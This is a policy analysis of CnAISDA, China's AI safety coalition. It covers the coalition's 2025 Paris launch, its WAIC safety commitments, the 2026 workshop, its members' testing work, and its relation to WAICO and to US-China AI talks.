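Most of these details come from the members themselves. The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) wrote the reports on the first and third events, and CAICT wrote the account of the second, which Secrss (2025) reposted. Each was describing events it had helped run, so it had some reason to give itself credit.

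### Paris, February 2025

The launch was a one-day official side event of the summit. I-AIIG reported that more than 60 AI specialists took part, over 150 people registered on site, and more than 140,000 watched online.

Four of the six Chinese speakers whom I-AIIG names came from Tsinghua. In addition to Yao and Xue, there were Shen Weixing, a law professor who outlined China's plans for AI legislation, and Tang Jie, a computer scientist who spoke about the path to machines that think like humans. CAICT's vice-president, Wei Liang, presented Chinese work on safety standards and industry pledges. The sixth speaker ran an AI laboratory at the industry ministry. Peking University, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory sent people to the event, but I-AIIG does not mention any of them giving a speech.

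Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, one of the foreign speakers, made much the same case for CnAISDA as its founders did. Cass-Beggs argued that managing extreme risks, such as losing control of frontier AI, depends on coordination among the few countries with the most advanced technology, and saw a global network of AI safety institutes as the key to managing them.

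CnAISDA also handed out a document in English and Chinese, which Singer and colleagues reprint. It makes six proposals:

1. a global system of AI safety governance, with the United Nations as the main forum and the safety institutes sharing what they know about common risks;
2. cooperation against misuse, including disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals;
3. scientific agreement on risks and "red lines" (things that AI systems must never do), with early warning of systems that could cause a catastrophe;
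4. more sharing of information on standards, regulation and research among governments, companies and research institutions;
5. joint technical work, through international research networks and expert panels that would identify and assess risks;
6. help for developing countries, including platforms for testing AI systems.

The first proposal is more ambitious than it looks, because it would also have the international community track the most advanced systems and be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". That would be hard to combine with the open release of powerful models, which Fu Ying defended in the same week, because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

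The English version of the third proposal calls for early warning "thresholds", meaning levels of danger fixed in advance, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning. This makes the English version more demanding, though the difference may just be due to loose translation.

None of the six points assigns a task to a member or sets a date. Most are requests for government action, so the document works better as an opening position for talks with foreign institutes than as a work plan for the eight members.

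### The 2025 plenary and the safety commitments

CnAISDA's next major public event was a three-hour plenary session at WAIC on 26 July 2025. Concordia AI notes that it was the first main forum or plenary at the conference to focus explicitly on AI safety. Turing Award winners Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and David Patterson took part. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could use advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers, panels of Chinese and foreign experts discussed subjects including technical verification and the systemic risks of AI agents.

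It is not clear which member organised the plenary. Its main document, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, states that CnAISDA's members launched the commitments and that CAICT "led and promoted" them. Yu presented them alongside representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CCID and other bodies.

The framework revises a pledge that the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), whose secretariat is CAICT, published in December 2024. Companies that sign it make seven promises.

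| Subject | What companies promise | Change from December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety management | Appoint a responsible leader and specialist teams; manage risks from development to use | None |
| 2. Testing | Attack their own models to find weaknesses before each release or update | None |
| 3. Data | Look for tampering with training data; protect trade secrets and users' privacy | None |
| 4. Infrastructure | Monitor hardware and software; prepare for security incidents | None |
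| 5. Transparency | Publish what a model can do, its limits and its possible risks | None |
| 6. Frontier risks | Research frontier safety; assess and prevent misuse in high-risk settings | Broader, but without the earlier mention of agents and embodied AI |
| 7. International cooperation | Join global discussions and share good practice; help the public to understand AI | New |

The revision barely changed what companies must do about their models. Concordia AI observed that the sixth commitment does not define the frontier risks companies are supposed to prevent. The first commitment lets companies set their own "realistic" baselines for risk. By comparison, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers from several countries made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, called for concrete thresholds that would trigger action to reduce a risk.

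In October 2025, AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. CAICT planned to follow up on the Chinese commitments through disclosure and testing. It had already collected 43 examples of how companies were carrying them out, but Concordia AI found these too general to reveal much about any one company.

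The seventh commitment, on international cooperation, is closest to CnAISDA's purpose. It gave the members something to show foreign visitors, and CAICT reported that the visitors praised China's work on voluntary commitments.

Accounts conflict over who signed the new version. Concordia AI reports that a website run by CAICT and the AIIA listed five new companies (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) alongside the original 17, which would make 22. The AI developer DeepSeek was one of the 17, but AI Frontiers describes it as "conspicuously absent" from the second round.

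Both could be right if the website kept the names of everyone who signed in December 2024 and only some of them signed again. The website's examples cover six commitments, as in the old version, rather than seven. This is only weak evidence that the old names were kept, because CAICT started collecting the examples in March, before it published the seventh commitment. If the old names were kept, some of the original companies may never have agreed to the new wording on frontier risks and international cooperation.

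### The 2026 workshop

A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening workshop at WAIC on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure. It had four co-hosts. Three were from Tsinghua (I-AIIG, Fu's Center for International Security and Strategy, and Yao's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences). The fourth, the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, is not a known member of CnAISDA.

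More than 70 people took part, including conference delegates from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies, according to the Institute for AI International Governance. The founders had this kind of audience in mind.

The programme was more technical than the one in Paris. Yao described Tsinghua's work on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. He named three main types of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". Xue spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, and Xu Wei, also of Tsinghua, spoke about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model", a scale for rating how well developed an organisation's safety work is.

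The participants then discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards and what role AI safety research institutions should play. The second topic suggests that CnAISDA's role was still open to debate 17 months after its launch. I-AIIG reported no agreement or joint statement, only a plan to continue evaluation research, standards work and dialogue with foreign institutes.

### One member leads and CnAISDA lends its name

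The three events suggest that one member, or a few closely connected bodies, takes charge of a task with its own staff and acts under the shared CnAISDA name. No member has described this as a rule, but CnAISDA has no known staff of its own, so it could hardly work any other way.

The evidence for this is strongest for the 2025 commitments, because their text names CAICT as the leader. We know who organised the Paris event and the 2026 workshop, but not who wrote the initiative or chose the speakers. The events also fit a narrower description, in which Tsinghua runs CnAISDA's affairs and CAICT takes over when companies are involved. An event led by BAAI or Peking University would show that the method extends to the other members, but there is no sign of one so far.

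The arrangement benefits the member in charge. If CAICT had reissued the commitments through the AIIA alone, they would have been an industry pledge. With CnAISDA's name on them, they came from a group that represents China abroad. But foreigners cannot tell how far the other members agree with what one of them has produced. No known document from the three events carries the separate signatures of all eight members.

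### Model testing and the American Entity List

Despite this cooperation, the members that test models still do so separately, and no joint testing programme was publicly known by early December 2026.

Even so, the members have specialised somewhat. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that institutions in Shanghai are building many of the technical tools for evaluating frontier models, while those in Beijing work out which risks to test for and why. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluation platform, OpenCompass, covers hundreds of benchmarks. The laboratory also trains large models, which gives its staff experience that outside testers lack.

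But this division of labour does not follow CnAISDA's membership. On the Beijing side, Triolo includes both Tsinghua and Zeng Yi's institute, which is not a member. Triolo sees spreading work across many institutions as China's usual way of governing strategic technologies, and counts CnAISDA as only one part of that arrangement.

According to the same article, Tsinghua works on safety maturity models, but a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented one at the 2026 workshop. The two members may be developing it together, though neither account mentions a joint project. If they are, it would be the closest thing to shared technical work under CnAISDA's name.

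CnAISDA also cannot give its members powers they don't already have. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory could require companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release. The laboratory also develops models, so it would be evaluating its competitors' models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) likewise concluded that no institution in China was clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks.

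BAAI's place on the US Entity List makes technical work with Americans even harder. An American institute could probably discuss evaluation methods at a meeting that BAAI attended, but sharing software or access to a model would be riskier. AI Frontiers warned that the boundary between the two is unclear for a subject as technical as AI.

The lead-member method partly avoids this. An American organisation could, for example, work with Tsinghua on a project that did not involve BAAI. A partnership with CnAISDA as a whole would be much harder, because it would mean working with all eight members at once.

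Members of the American delegation attended the 2026 workshop, so the listing has not ended contact. That month, the request Graylin heard most often from Chinese contacts was for removal from American sanctions and export-control lists. Graylin mentions Alibaba and Tencent in this connection, but not BAAI.

### Has WAICO replaced CnAISDA?

In an analysis of a safety framework that China released in September 2025, the newsletter Geopolitechs predicted that the then-proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO, which it called WAIO) would replace CnAISDA as China's "main vehicle for AI safety governance". Premier Li Qiang had proposed the international organisation at WAIC that July. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported that details were still sparse when Xi and a vice foreign minister repeated the proposal that autumn.

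Twenty-nine countries established WAICO on 16 July 2026 by signing its founding agreement. It is an intergovernmental organisation outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), based in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, but no major Western democracy.

CnAISDA organised its workshop two days after the signing, and I-AIIG, reporting on the event, still described CnAISDA as representing China in exchanges with foreign safety institutes. So WAICO had not replaced CnAISDA then, when a handover would have been most natural.

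One reason is that the two bodies do different jobs. WAICO brings governments together, and Graylin and colleagues describe it as an effort to build infrastructure and skills in developing countries. CnAISDA deals with specialists in AI safety, many of them from countries outside WAICO. Caixin Global and Graylin each name some of WAICO's founders, and neither list includes any of the six countries that sent delegations to the workshop, though both lists are incomplete.

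The forecast was more accurate about political importance. Xi presented WAICO as a milestone in a keynote speech and promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years. CnAISDA has never had comparable attention from China's leaders. If "main vehicle" means the body through which China hopes to shape global rules on AI, the term already fits WAICO better than CnAISDA.

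WAICO could still take over some of CnAISDA's work. The action plan that WAIC released in July 2025 called for shared platforms whose safety tests several countries would accept, and the 2026 workshop discussed mutual recognition of standards. If WAICO started to set standards for such tests, its work would overlap with CnAISDA's. WAICO is only five months old, so it is too early to know whether this will happen.

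There is also a diplomatic reason to keep both CnAISDA and WAICO. According to Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, some in American policy circles see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US initiative on the supply chain for AI data centres. CnAISDA, a looser body run by academics, may find it easier to keep talking to Americans, though no Chinese official has given this as a reason for keeping it.

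### The international network and the US–China talks

As of early December 2026, there was no known announcement that CnAISDA had joined, or applied to join, the international network of AI safety institutes, which was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

This is a poor result if membership was one of the original aims. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, writes that China did not want to be left out when the Biden administration was preparing the network's first meeting in 2024. Foreign contacts told the Chinese side that it would need an institute to be considered. Several parts of the bureaucracy then competed to control the new body, and the government settled on a coalition. Sheehan heard some of this privately and does not name the sources, but his account matches DigiChina's view, before the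 launch, that CnAISDA was an attempt to gain a place in international discussions.

Some Chinese experts now see the network as part of the problem. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes a view within the Chinese delegation that the United States was using the network to set common methods of model evaluation without China. Some feared that China would respond with its own standards and that AI governance would split into blocs.

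CnAISDA's place in official US-China talks is also uncertain. The two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI during President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reported that the agenda and participants were still unclear. It quoted two specialists from Fu's centre at Tsinghua but did not mention CnAISDA. The dialogue was still under discussion in mid-October, when Concordia AI published a brief on what would come next after another meeting between Xi and Trump. As of early December, no known public list of participants included CnAISDA.

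Asia Society named CnAISDA among the Chinese bodies with a stake in the dialogue, but that does not guarantee it a place at the talks. At the previous round, in Geneva in May 2024, all the Chinese participants came from ministries and other central government or party bodies. Sheehan expects a similar delegation this time, probably led by the NDRC or the foreign ministry, and considers the Cyberspace Administration of China the best counterpart on mandatory testing.

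Sheehan also reports hearing that CnAISDA comes under the NDRC, although it is not formally part of the government. No public document confirms this. If it is true, CnAISDA would have a link to one of the likely leaders of the Chinese delegation, and the NDRC could call on CnAISDA's experts without giving it a formal role.

For the same reason, individual members may matter more to the talks than CnAISDA does. Sheehan observes that the Chinese people best placed to deal with Americans often lack power, while those with power often lack the experience or the wish to do so. CnAISDA's academics are mostly in the first group. If the two governments set up technical working groups, the industry ministry could send CAICT's testing specialists in its own delegation.
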